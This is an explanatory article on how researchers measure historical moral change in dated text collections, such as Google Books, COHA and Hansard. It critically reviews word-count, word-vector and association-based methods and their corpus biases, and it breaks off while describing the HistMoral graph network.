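# Tracking Historical Moral Change in Text and Extrapolating Its Direction

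## The written record and what it can show about moral change

Historians, psychologists and computer scientists measure how moral attitudes shifted over decades and centuries using large collections of dated text, mostly old books, newspapers and parliamentary speeches. Some count moral words, some compare which words appear near a given word in different decades, and in recent years a few groups have trained language models only on old text. One project tries to learn how morals change over time, so that developers could align AI systems with where human values are heading.

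Slavery is a common example. Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative analysis of culture using millions of digitized books*, counted the word "slavery" in books that Google had scanned. In the books from 1861 it occurs 21,460 times, on 11,687 pages of 1,208 books, or about 55 times per million words. Its frequency peaked in the early 1860s, during the American Civil War, and again between 1955 and 1968, during the civil rights movement. These counts measure attention to slavery, not attitudes towards it. Abolitionists and slaveholders both used the word, and the second peak came about ninety years after the United States had abolished slavery. The words that appear around it are a better guide to attitude. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, found that "slavery" lay on the border between virtue and vice in the 1800s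 and then drifted towards vice.

Even so, a curve of this kind describes only what was printed, which is loosely related to what people did or believed. The evidence for what they did is in laws, shipping records and census returns. Britain legislated in 1833 to end slavery in most of its colonies, and the United States abolished it in 1865, five years after a census had counted nearly four million enslaved people. Beliefs are harder to establish. Thomas Jefferson wrote against slavery while holding hundreds of people in it. Enslaved people, who presumably opposed slavery all along, left comparatively little writing, in part because several southern states made it a crime to teach them to read.

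Publishers, buyers and sometimes the state influenced what got printed. Michel and colleagues tracked names in German books under the Nazis and found that mentions of blacklisted philosophers fell by 76%, while mentions of Nazi party members rose by 500%. These shifts may partly reflect changes in what Germans believed, but the regime was also burning books it opposed, so the counts alone can't show how many people changed their minds.

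Moral change is any shift over time in what a society treats as right, wrong or morally important. Moral progress is moral change for the better, so it presupposes a standard for what counts as better. Slavery is a slightly misleading example because hardly anyone disputes the standard in that case, and the agreement comes from outside the data. The German curves are just as clear, and they record a change for the worse. Philosophers dispute what the standard is and whether there is one, and no amount of text will settle that.

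One reason to measure moral change is curiosity about history and psychology. Moralization is the process by which a concept gains moral relevance, meaning an association with morality, whether as good or bad. Psychologists study it mostly in laboratories and over short periods. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues point out in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* that such studies cannot cover the moralization of slavery or duelling, which happened generations ago, and that attitudes to smoking took decades to change.

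The other motive is moral. Many people lived comfortably alongside slavery and thought themselves decent. The present probably has similar errors, which are hard to notice from within the period. If researchers could reconstruct in which genres the condemnation of slavery began and how long before the law changed, a similar early pattern today might deserve a second look. This is more a hope than a result, and a growing literature does not show that a moral view is right, since eugenics once had one too.

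### The tools in brief

A corpus is a collection of texts that researchers use as data. In a historical corpus each text has a date.

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents how a word is used. A program computes the list from the words that occur nearby, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The vector for "cruel" is close to the one for "brutal" and far from the one for "Tuesday". Text from the 1850s and text from the 1950s yield different vectors for the same word, and the difference is evidence that the word's usage changed.

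A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with their answers. It is a common part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions.

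Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from social psychology, sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (which some authors call sanctity). Each has a good and a bad pole, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating, which makes ten categories. For historical work, the most important product of the theory is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list that psychologists built in 2009, because anyone can search for its words in any dated text. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books*, for example, applied a revised version, with separate lists of virtue and vice words, to American, British and Spanish-language books from 1900 to 2019. The dictionary's weakness is that modern psychologists chose the words, and a Victorian moralist would have used different ones.

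### The main corpora and their gaps

Google Books is the largest corpus. Google scanned books from more than 40 university libraries and released yearly counts of n-grams, which are single words or short runs of words. The first version covered 5.2 million books, about 4% of all books ever published, and included 361 billion words of English. The 2019 English version has over eight million books and about two trillion words, according to *Who you are or what you have*, a study of the terms that books and newspapers use for groups of people. Google added a newer dataset in July 2024. Michel and colleagues had 60 million words for 1800, 1.4 billion for 1900 and 8 billion for 2000, across all languages. Publishers brought out only about 500,000 English books before the nineteenth century, according to Google, so a phrase in a single early book can make that phrase's frequency spike. Google also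 leaves out serials, poor scans and any phrase that occurs in fewer than 40 books. The 40-book minimum keeps the files manageable, but it can hide the early signs of a minority opinion.

The Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) is about a four-thousandth of that size, but its compilers chose the contents with some care, and it is more balanced than Google Books. *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English* lists 475 million words in more than 100,000 texts from the 1820s to the 2010s, drawn from fiction, popular magazines, newspapers, non-fiction books, and film and television scripts. The balance is not perfect. The compilers say fiction and scripts together make up 54–57% of every decade, but their own table gives 49.3% for the 1920s and 57.7% for the 1970s. The corpus also has no newspapers before the 1860s, though they supply 14% of the words by the 1920s, and no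 scripts before the 1930s.

For recent decades, many researchers have used *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (Sandhaus, 2008), which contains over 1.8 million articles from January 1987 to June 2007 but excludes the wire-service stories the paper also ran. A single newspaper has one editorial line and one sort of reader, though it stays roughly the same kind of source from year to year. The data provider had withdrawn the corpus from its distributor's catalogue by February 2024, and the distributor's page now marks it as no longer available, so researchers who don't already have the data may be unable to check old results.

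Early English Books Online covers the other end of the timeline, from the first book printed in English, in 1475, to 1700. It contains page images of more than 125,000 volumes. Text Creation Partnership's *Early English Books Online (EEBO) TCP* describes how typists turned about 60,000 of these works into searchable text by 2020. The partnership began with authors named in a standard bibliography of English literature, which favoured canonical writers, and later broadened its selection. It preferred first editions and set aside periodicals and almanacs. Bibles, psalters and prayer books, which printers reissued constantly, appear in only a few editions each. This was a sensible use of a transcription budget, but it means that the moral texts people met most often in the seventeenth century carry about as much weight as a pamphlet few people bought.

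Hansard, the record of debates at Westminster, is a large source of reported speech, but for a long time it was not a transcript. Alexander (2023), in *Speech in the British Hansard*, describes a corpus of 1.6 billion words and 7.6 million speeches and interruptions from 1803 to 2005, and the UK Data Service lists a version with 2 billion words that runs to 2023. According to McGill University, Hansard was compiled largely from newspaper reports until 1878, and then printed speeches that might be a third of their original length; only from 1909 is the text substantially verbatim. The newspaper reports also changed. History of Parliament's *Reporting debates in the Victorian Commons* (2026) recounts that by the late 1840s satirical and descriptive sketches were displacing the reports on which Hansard relied. Members also rewrote their speeches before publication. The UK Parliament's own history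 quotes a newspaper of 1853 which complained that many a printed speech was no more what the member had said "than it is a Welsh ballad". An apparent shift in the moral language of MPs around 1878 or 1909 could therefore reflect changes in reporting, which researchers have to rule out before treating it as moral change.

All these sources leave out most people of their time, who either could not write or were never published. For the nineteenth century that includes most of the poor, and women and colonial subjects appear far more often as topics than as authors. Court records help slightly, because clerks took down what servants and shopkeepers said under oath, but they are a tiny part of the text researchers use to train models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Harvard's library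 books made up 97.7% of that text, Hansard 0.36% and the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, 0.07%.

A library corpus also doesn't measure how widely each book was read. It holds roughly one copy of each book, plus some reprints, so *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which Xie and colleagues call central to the American anti-slavery movement, counts about as much as any other novel of its length. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* acknowledges that such studies assume print culture represents culture as a whole, and that this assumption may not always hold.

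### When the mix of genres changes

False trends arise when the mix of writers or texts in the record changes over time. Missing voices would distort a trend less if the same voices were missing throughout.

Suppose a corpus contains only religious tracts and novels, and a researcher measures the share of gambling mentions that condemn gambling. In both 1850 and 1950, tracts condemn it in 80% of their mentions and novels in 30%. But tracts supply 60% of the mentions in 1850 and only 20% in 1950.

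| | Mentions from tracts | Mentions from novels | Tracts condemning | Novels condemning | Whole corpus condemning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 60% | 40% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| 1950, attitudes unchanged | 20% | 80% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 1950, both genres stricter | 20% | 80% | 90% | 45% | 54% |

The whole-corpus figure is the average of the genres' rates of condemnation, weighted by each genre's share of the corpus. For 1850 that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and for 1950 it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. Condemnation seems to have dropped by a third, though the rate within each genre is unchanged. In the last row, the average falls from 60% to 54% even though the rate rises in both genres.

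Dividing by the number of words or books in each year, as Google does, corrects for the growing volume of print but not for the changing mix of texts. Reweighting the 1950 rates by the 1850 shares gives 60% for the unchanged case and 72% for the stricter one, which is the right direction both times. But reweighting answers a narrower question. If readers really did abandon tracts for novels, that shift was part of how the culture changed, and fixed weights exclude it.

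Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, showed that something like this had happened in the most popular corpus of all. Their culprit was scientific writing, whose share of Google Books grew through the twentieth century. They measured how far the vocabulary of two periods differs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the frequencies of word *i* in the two periods and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, it is

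½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*).

The result is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and 1 bit when the periods share no words. Because it is a sum over words, it also shows which words contribute most to the difference. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the top two contributors were the opening and closing parentheses. "Data", "percent" and "model" also ranked high, and capitalized "Figure", as in a diagram's caption, had overtaken lowercase "figure" in the 1960s. Even the first version of Google's English Fiction set contained many medical journals.

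This had already misled people. Michel and colleagues found that mentions of "1880" took 32 years to fall to half their peak while mentions of "1973" took only ten, and concluded that societies were forgetting their past faster. Pechenick and colleagues found that mentions of years reached ever higher peaks in the full corpus but not in properly filtered fiction, and traced the difference to citations in scientific papers. The faster decline may also come from citations, which casts a good deal of doubt on Michel's conclusion.

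They advised researchers to use only the 2012 version of the fiction set, or else to account properly for the biases of the whole corpus. The fiction set has problems too. Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and for most of the war "Lanny" appears in the set more often than "Hitler". The original problem, a surplus of academic texts, also remains. *Performative planning creates a values mismatch between wildfire plans and community needs*, a recent study that used Google's counts to gauge American culture, still lists it among their known biases.

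Reweighting the texts by genre would be the natural fix, but it requires knowing the genre of every text, and Google's public files, for copyright reasons, carry no information about individual books. A corpus with a planned mix of genres, such as COHA, avoids this problem but is smaller. Xie and colleagues tried both and got better results from Google's all-genre data, which they then used for their main findings, including the one on slavery, although Pechenick and colleagues warn against that data. The distortion is probably limited here, because the sharpest fall in the moral standing of "slavery" comes around the 1860s, before the growth in scientific text starts around 1900.

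The remaining check is to replicate a trend in a second corpus. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* tracked words for reasoning and for intuition in Google Books and found the same trends in the *New York Times*, in fiction alone, and in the books that remained after removing fiction. The collecting habits of university libraries cannot explain a trend in a newspaper, but broader editorial habits might, because both corpora consist of edited prose by professional writers.

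It is hard to settle whether a trend reflects a change in language or in the mix of books, as an exchange in 2021 shows. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues had reported a surge, in recent decades, of phrases that mark distorted thinking. Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, attributed it to a growing share of fiction in Google Books after 2000. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021), in *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*, agreed that the phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they calculated that the extra fiction would raise the count by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they had observed, and when they subtracted the fiction counts, the curve hardly changed. Their reply is fairly convincing about fiction, but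 it leaves open how the mix of other books had changed, which nobody can check from the public files.

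## Measuring moral sentiment with word counts and word vectors

The simplest way to look for moral change in a corpus is to choose moral words and count how often they occur each year. Kesebir and Kesebir did this for American books from 1901 to 2000 in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America* (2012). They expected moral language to fade as Americans became more individualistic, and on the whole it did. General terms such as "conscience", "decency" and "virtue" became rarer, as did 37 of 50 words for particular virtues, such as "honesty", "patience" and "humbleness".

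The result depends a good deal on the method, though. Prinzing, who researches character education at Wake Forest University, counted the same 50 words from 1800 to 2022 and found a steep fall in the nineteenth century, no significant change between 1900 and 1999, and a rise since 2000. The Kesebirs had correlated each word's frequency with the year, so a rare word like "humbleness" counted as much as a common one like "love". Prinzing fitted one model to the raw frequencies, which gives common words much more weight. Most virtue words can therefore become rarer while their combined frequency holds steady. The choice of dates matters too. Language Log's *Ngram morality* criticised a newspaper column that had merged the Kesebirs' result with two other word counts into one story of moral decline. In one of those counts, words like "duty" declined from the early nineteenth century, while the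 other was used to blame changes since 1960. A reader of the post added that "ought" may be dying out simply because people now write "should".

In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) widened the search to 304 words and word stems from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. They counted these terms in Google's English-language books from all countries, from 1900 to 2007. They expressed each term's yearly figure as a percentage of its peak year, then averaged these percentages across the terms in each list.

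| List | What it contains | Trend, 1900–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| General morality | "good", "bad", "evil", "wrong" | Steep fall until about 1980, then a steep rise |
| Care | Words about suffering, cruelty and protection | Slow fall until about 1960, with short rises around both world wars; steep rise from about 1980 |
| Fairness | Words about equality and rights; "unfair", "unjust" | Nearly flat, then a fall from the late 1970s |
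| Loyalty | "family", "group", "nation"; "enemy", "foreign" | Steady rise |
| Authority | Words about respect and obedience; "defy", "rebel" | Fall until about 1950, rise to a peak in the late 1960s, then a fall |
| Purity | Words about sanctity and contamination | Steep fall until about 1980, then a rise |

The use of words on the general list falls until about 1980, matching the Kesebirs' decline, and then rises. Wheeler and colleagues tentatively connect the reversal to the conservative revival under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The trends for fairness and loyalty mean less than they seem to. When the researchers split the fairness list at random into halves, the halves moved in opposite directions over the century (a reliability of −0.82, where a sound list would be close to 1), so the average describes hardly any of the words in it. The steady rise of loyalty words combines two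 different trends. "Family", "group" and "nation" rose until about 1970 and then slipped, while "enemy", "foreign" and "terrorist" were flat or falling until the mid-1960s and then rose steeply. Scientists also use "group" often, and their share of Google Books was growing.

As with "slavery", these counts can't distinguish approval from condemnation. The authority list peaked in the late 1960s largely because of its vice words, such as "defy", "disobey" and "rebel". The peak is good evidence that writers were arguing about authority, but poor evidence of which side was winning. Dividing the list into virtues and vices doesn't help, because psychologists assigned those labels, and a writer can use "obedience" with contempt. In their article, Wheeler and colleagues refer to the "cultural salience" of moral terms, which is a fair name for what they counted. Their summary for general readers,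 The Conversation's *Changing morals*, goes beyond what the counts can establish when it reports that people value care and compassion more than they did in the 1980s.

### Placing a concept between virtue and vice

Xie and colleagues use word vectors to judge a concept by the words around it, and several later studies reuse their procedure.

They start with word vectors from HistWords, a project that trained a separate set on the text of each decade from the 1800s to the 1990s. Each training run begins with random numbers, so the vectors of two decades don't share an orientation. HistWords therefore rotates the sets to line them up as closely as possible. Rotation leaves the distances between words within a decade unchanged.

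The seed words, which stand for the moral categories, come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. For words with no moral content, Xie and colleagues used a survey in which people had rated nearly 14,000 English words for pleasantness. They took as many words from the neutral middle of the scale as they had moral seed words.

The classifier works at three levels. For moral relevance, it compares a concept with the moral seeds and the neutral seeds. For moral polarity, it compares the concept with the virtue seeds and the vice seeds. At the finest level it uses ten sets of seeds, one for each pole of the five moral foundations. In every case it averages the vectors of each seed set into a single point, the centroid, and measures the straight-line distance from the concept's vector to each centroid. If *q* is the concept's vector and *m_c* is the centroid of category *c*, the probability of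 that category is

*p*(*c* | *q*) = exp(−‖*q* − *m_c*‖) / Σ_k exp(−‖*q* − *m_k*‖),

where the sum runs over all the categories at that level. Nearer centroids get higher probabilities, and the probabilities add up to 1.

As an invented example, suppose that in the 1850s a word lies at distance 1.0 from the virtue centroid and 1.4 from the vice centroid. Its probability of being negative is e^(−1.4) / (e^(−1.0) + e^(−1.4)), or 0.247 / (0.368 + 0.247), which is about 0.40. If by the 1950s the distances are 1.5 and 0.9, the probability is 0.407 / (0.223 + 0.407), or about 0.65. With two categories, the probability depends only on the difference between the distances. The log odds of virtue over vice equal the distance to vice minus the distance to virtue, or 0.4 in the 1850s and −0.6 in the 1950s.

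To test the classifier, the researchers removed one seed word at a time, recomputed the centroids, and checked whether the classifier assigned the removed word to its own category.

| Level | Chance | Google Books, average of all decades 1800–1999 | Google Books, 1990s | COHA, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral relevance | 50% | 82% | 84% | 78% |
| Moral polarity | 50% | 89% | 90% | 80% |
| Ten categories | 10% | 64% | 59% | 40% |

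Xie and colleagues report in their paper's supplement that these accuracies have a standard deviation of only one or two percentage points across the twenty decades. They kept the centroids because three more elaborate classifiers did about equally well.

The polarity scores also correlate at 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant 12,293 words are. This is a loose check, because pleasant things, such as desserts, aren't necessarily virtuous. The comparison with moral opinions provides even weaker evidence. On eight topics from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, including abortion, gambling and divorce, the correlations were 0.43 for relevance and 0.48 for polarity. With only eight data points, correlations of that size can easily arise by chance. The survey also covered 40 countries, while the vectors come from English books. HistMoral, a later framework, extends the comparison with people's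 answers.

### What the curves show

Over the two centuries, "democracy" moves from the vice side to the virtue side. Its closest category is subversion in the 1800s and fairness in the 1990s, which is plausible because democracy was once seen as a threat to monarchy. "Slavery" drifts towards vice, but its moral relevance has no significant trend, so only its polarity changes.

These movements are very small. The fitted line for "slavery" falls by 0.00013 a year in log odds, or about 0.026 over two hundred years, which changes the probability by less than one percentage point. For "democracy" the change is about one and a half points. Both curves stay within roughly 0.05 of zero in log odds, so every probability lies between about 0.49 and 0.51. No real word in the paper comes near the 25-point change in the invented example above. This is probably because the average of many vectors is near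 the middle of the space, so any given word is almost equally far from both centroids. Only the direction of a curve and its size relative to other curves are informative, so 0.51 is not the share of people who condemned slavery.

The classifier's fine categories are less trustworthy than its polarity. It puts "slavery" under cheating in the 1800s and under subversion in the 1990s, but most people would not name either as what makes slavery wrong. The paper's opening figure and its table of fast-changing words are also inconsistent about whether "democracy" started under subversion or authority.

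Xie and colleagues then ran the 10,000 most common nouns through the classifier to see which had moved most. "Propaganda" moved furthest towards vice, switching from authority to subversion around 1910, shortly before the First World War gave the word its bad reputation. "Abortion" gained moral relevance fastest. But "cheerfulness", "candour" and "exertion" are also among the ten steepest shifts towards vice. Perhaps people stopped valuing these traits as the Victorians had, or perhaps the words just went out of fashion and then appeared in unusual contexts. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent record to check these shifts against.

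In a regression on 606 nouns whose moral relevance had changed, abstract nouns drifted towards moral relevance faster than concrete ones, and common nouns faster than rare ones. Word length made no significant difference. To test whether the links with concreteness and frequency reflected historical change, the researchers shuffled the order of the decades 1,000 times, and the links disappeared.

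### Concern for people, animals and the environment

Many philosophers and psychologists believe that the moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare people care about, has expanded since the Enlightenment. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) tested this with the HistWords vectors. It used 84 words in six equal groups: family members, ingroups ("ally", "neighbour"), marginalized people ("beggar", "disabled"), outgroups ("foreigner", "rival"), animals, and the environment.

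Their measure uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a word such as "river", they averaged its similarity to 18 words of concern, including "care" and "sympathy", and subtracted its average similarity to 11 words of indifference, including "apathy" and "neglect". They then standardised the scores within each decade. A higher score means the word is used more like the concern words than like the indifference words.

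The scores rose from the 1830s to the 1990s, with a slope (β) of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18). They rose more for marginalized people than for family and ingroups, by 0.25 (0.02 to 0.47), but there was still an increase of 0.08 with the marginalized group excluded. Leach and colleagues call the trends "generally quite modest". The gaps between groups are far larger, with family words averaging 1.48 over the whole period and outgroup words −0.49.

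The 84 words also moved closer to pleasant words in general, by 0.10, which could mean that books became more positive about everything. The slope for concern was still 0.09 after the researchers controlled for this, and controlling for how often the words occur made no difference. They also found an increase of 0.13 in both Google's fiction set and COHA, which makes a changing mix of genres a less likely explanation. This replication is limited because too many words were missing from the smaller sets. It compares 38 of the 84 words with seven concern words and has no indifference words, which removes the contrast that defined the measure. One of the seven is "concerning", which in older prose usually means "about".

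Word counts give the opposite result. *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2024) covers 15 million books in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. For each year from 1800 to 2000, Jetter computed the percentage of words from the care and fairness lists, which he treats as universal values, and subtracted the percentage from the loyalty and authority lists, which he treats as communal. In all six languages, the difference fell by two to three standard deviations between the first decade of the nineteenth century and the last decade of the twentieth, although in four it began to rise sometime after 1950. The long decline remained when he removed the most frequent words.

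Both findings can be true. Jetter measures how much of the printed page consists of care and fairness words, and Leach and colleagues measure which other words are used in similar ways. Care words could become rarer overall while a growing share of them concerned strangers and animals. Like any word count, Jetter's measure also doesn't account for context. The communal list includes words like "terrorist" and "rebel" as well as "nation", and a book that denounces nationalism adds to the count. The vector measure seems closer to what people mean by an expanding circle, but it relies on just 29 words for concern and indifference, and the change it shows is small.

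### Tracing a shift to particular documents

In *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021), Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues extended Xie's classifier to identify the texts that produced a change, whereas a curve only gives its date. They applied the method mostly to news. It needs complete documents, so it doesn't work on Google's public word counts.

To score Bill Clinton in the *New York Times*, for example, the program collects each month's articles that mention him and keeps only the sentences containing his name. It then deletes his name, grammatical words such as "the", and any word that Xie's classifier labels morally neutral. For each article, it averages the vectors of the remaining words, and the classifier turns that average into a probability, such as the probability of positive polarity. Clinton's score for the month is the mean of these probabilities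 over all the articles.

The program then looks for abrupt changes. It compares the average score before and after each month with the same comparison in randomly rearranged copies of the series, and marks the months where the real shift is unusually large. Separately, a topic model sorts the vocabulary of the articles into ten topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. To find the source of a shift, the program recomputes the later score ten times, each time giving less weight to articles on one topic, and picks the topic whose removal brings the score closest to its earlier level. In symbols, it minimises

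Δ*S* = | *P*(after, without topic *o*) − *P*(before) |.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a politician's score falls from 0.52 to 0.47. Discounting the articles about a lawsuit brings the score back to 0.51, which is 0.01 below the original. Discounting those about the budget gives 0.46, which is 0.06 below the original. The lawsuit is then the source of the fall, and the articles with the largest share of that topic are the source documents.

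To explain the fall in moral sentiment toward Clinton between December 1997 and March 1998, the program selected a topic whose leading words include "intern", "lawyer", "Starr" and "Lewinsky". A standard statistical method for finding influential data points selected articles that explained the shift about equally well but were less related to one another. Ramezani and colleagues also compared their scores with human labels on tweets. The model's polarity scores correlated with the labels at 0.81 when it was given each tweet's topic and at 0.64 when it wasn't.

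The other historical cases are less reassuring. The researchers examined seven episodes and reported that every topic fitted the event. For Saddam Hussein in 2003, however, the leading words are "Dean", "Lieberman", "Kerry" and "nomination", which belong to the Democratic presidential primary. George W. Bush's measured moral polarity fell between August and December 2001, with "attack", "Taliban" and "hijacker" as the source, even though his approval rating reached about 90% that September. The newspaper may have been cooler towards Bush than the public was, but a simpler explanation is that sentences about him now contained words about mass murder, and the average doesn't distinguish someone who commits a crime from the president who responds to it. China's score fell in much the same way in early 2003 because of SARS.

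This also affects how to read the slavery curve, which drops most sharply around the 1860s, when "slavery" appeared constantly beside words for rebellion, war and death. Some of the drop may reflect condemnation and some the vocabulary of the war, and nobody can separate the two without reading the documents. Ramezani and colleagues say they make only "minimal claims" about causes. Their method finds the texts that account for a shift in the score, and a person then has to read them to see whether anyone's moral judgement changed.

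### When the moral words themselves change

All these methods rely on a moral vocabulary whose meanings change over time. Nick Haslam, one of the three researchers behind the 1900–2007 counts, uses the term "concept creep" for the way words for harm, such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma", have broadened over the past half-century to cover more kinds of cases. The steep rise of care words after 1980 could therefore mean that writers discussed harm more, or that they applied the old words to things earlier writers had called something else. It is hard to say which of these counts as moral change. If people now call "abuse" what their grandparents called discipline, the broader use of the word is itself a sign of a new moral view, and a researcher who corrected for it would discard some of the evidence of moral change.

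Other words had no moral sense to begin with. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of moral semantics through metaphorization*, give the example of "discrimination", which in the 1820s meant telling physical objects apart, such as rocks of different sizes, and a century later meant social prejudice. To see whether this was typical, they selected words that are moral today and had gained moral relevance unusually fast since 1800, 375 from the Moral Foundations Dictionary and 429 from a historical thesaurus. They found the decade in which each word gained the most moral relevance, then compared how concrete people rate its 100 nearest neighbours from before and after that decade. On average the neighbours became more abstract, although English as a whole has become more concrete. The neighbours of vice words, but not of virtue words, also became more unpleasant. The same pattern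 appears in a dictionary-based record of metaphors over the past thousand years, where 242 of the 273 metaphors that link morality with another domain carry a word into morality and only 31 carry one out of it.

These findings complicate the use of modern moral dictionaries on old text. A seed word that had a physical meaning in 1820 adds physical associations to the 1820 centroid. Ramezani and colleagues avoid this by computing their centroids only from 1990s vectors, but then "moral" means "close to the moral vocabulary of the 1990s" in every decade. That is reasonable for explaining where today's moral words came from, which is their purpose, but it would be a poor way to discover what people in 1820 considered moral.

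The word under study can change its meaning too. According to Xie and colleagues, "gay" was morally irrelevant for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and then gained relevance. In the 1800s the word meant "spirited", and it came to denote homosexuality only in the 1930s. The measured rise in relevance therefore reflects a change in what the word refers to. Victorians had strong moral opinions about homosexuality, but they expressed them in other words, so a query for "gay" misses them.

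Researchers usually address the worry about seed words by testing the words in each decade. Xie and colleagues recompute the centroids from each decade's vectors, so the 1850s centroids reflect how the seed words were used in the 1850s. The method also doesn't depend on how well HistWords aligned the decades, because it only compares distances within one decade. Their accuracy figures show that the modern virtue words clustered together, apart from the vice words, almost as neatly in the 1800s as in the 1990s, which is fairly good evidence that the modern list still makes some sense when applied to old books. A list can fail this kind of test. In the word counts, the frequencies of the words on the fairness list did not move together over time, even though psychologists use the list without trouble on present-day text.

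Averaging also limits how far a few drifting words can move the centroid. If one word in a list of a hundred moves by a distance of 1, the centroid moves by only 0.01. But the curves for "slavery" and "democracy" stay within about 0.05 of zero, so five such words drifting in the same direction could in principle shift the centroid by as much as the deviations that researchers want to interpret.

Researchers can also repeat the analysis with different words. Leach and colleagues found a similar increase when they replaced their concern words with those of the care foundation. The shift towards abstract meanings appeared in the historical thesaurus as well as in the modern dictionary. Agreement between word lists makes it less likely that a few peculiar words caused the result, though modern scholars compiled all of the lists.

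A further check would compare moral words with non-moral words of similar frequency and age, because all of language drifts. In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) studied parliamentary text in five languages, with the English part going back to 1803, and found that grammar, meaning and conversational function generally change by comparable amounts within a language. They also had to discard about 8% of the oldest German pages, because scanning errors can look like linguistic change. Xie's shuffling test is less informative than a comparison with non-moral words, because it shows only that the order of the decades matters, and ordinary drift and gradual improvements in print quality follow that order too.

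None of these checks would reveal a moral concern that the modern list leaves out. Victorian moralists wrote a great deal about thrift and idleness, which have no foundation of their own in Moral Foundations Theory. If a concept became associated with idleness in 1850, the classifier would have to assign it to one of ten other categories or treat it as morally neutral, and the seed words would still score 89% on polarity. Researchers could test directly how much this matters by using seed words from the sermons and conduct books of the period, without changing the formula.

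## Reconstructing moral associations and checking them against people's answers

Scores from word vectors are only loosely connected to what people have told researchers. For HistMoral, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Ramezani and colleagues instead fitted a model to recent text and people's answers to a modern survey of word associations, then ran the same model on text from earlier decades.

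In the Small World of Words survey, participants see a cue word and give the first words that come to mind. The English data, collected from 2011 to 2018, has about 100 responses for each of more than 12,000 cues, mostly from native speakers in the United States. Someone who sees "cigarette" might answer "nicotine", which has no moral content, or "gross", which arguably does. *Moral Association Graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2024) proposed measuring a cue's moral relevance by the share of answers that are moral, on the theory that first reactions reveal moral intuitions.

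### Scoring a concept from its associations

HistMoral takes its moral words from two versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, 1,718 terms in all. The researchers dropped 13 words, such as "family" and "clean", that people often use without moral meaning. They also relabelled words whose pleasantness ratings clashed with the dictionary. For instance, the dictionary lists "war" as a virtue word for loyalty, but HistMoral counts it as negative.

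Suppose a cue has *T* responses and *M* of them are moral words, with *P* positive and *N* negative. Then

relevance = *M* / *T*

polarity = ½ + (*P* − *N*) / (2*T*).

Relevance is the proportion of responses that are moral. Polarity is the proportion that are morally positive, if every response that is neither positive nor negative counts as half. Here is an invented set of answers to "smoking":

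| Response | People | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| cigarette | 46 | Not moral |
| lungs | 30 | Not moral |
| harmful | 14 | Negative |
| addiction | 6 | Negative |
| health | 4 | Positive |

With 24 moral responses out of 100, relevance is 0.24. Polarity is ½ + (4 − 20)/200, or 0.42.

The polarity of 0.42 is close to the neutral value of 0.5, even though 20 of the 24 moral responses are negative, because the formula divides by all the responses and not only the moral ones. Polarity can therefore differ from 0.5 by at most half the relevance. If the moral responses doubled to 8 positive and 40 negative, polarity would fall to 0.34, although the ratio of positive to negative would be unchanged. A falling polarity curve can mean that people came to see a concept as worse, or that people who had always disliked it began to think of it in moral terms more often.

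### Replacing the survey with old text

This survey has no responses from 1860, so HistMoral estimates what they would have been. It uses COHA, split into decades from the 1850s to the 2000s, and leaves out earlier decades because they contain too few documents. It repeats the analysis with the *New York Times* for each year from 1987 to 2007.

For each period, the program builds a network of words. It removes grammatical words and connects two words if each is among the 100 words that most often occur right next to the other. The strength of the connection is

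*A*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, log [*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*j*))]),

where *p*(*i*) is the frequency of word *i* and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the frequency of the two words side by side. A pair that occurs ten times as often as it would by chance gets log 10, or about 2.3. A pair that occurs no more often than chance gets 0.

The program also represents how writers of the period used each word. It runs their sentences through BERT, a language model that Google trained on Wikipedia and a collection of recent books. BERT produces a vector for each use of a word, based on the context, and the program averages each word's vectors.

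A graph neural network, which computes a result for each point in a network from that point's data and its neighbours' data, then combines the connections with the vectors. It has two layers, and each computes

*H*′ = σ(*Â* *H* *W*).

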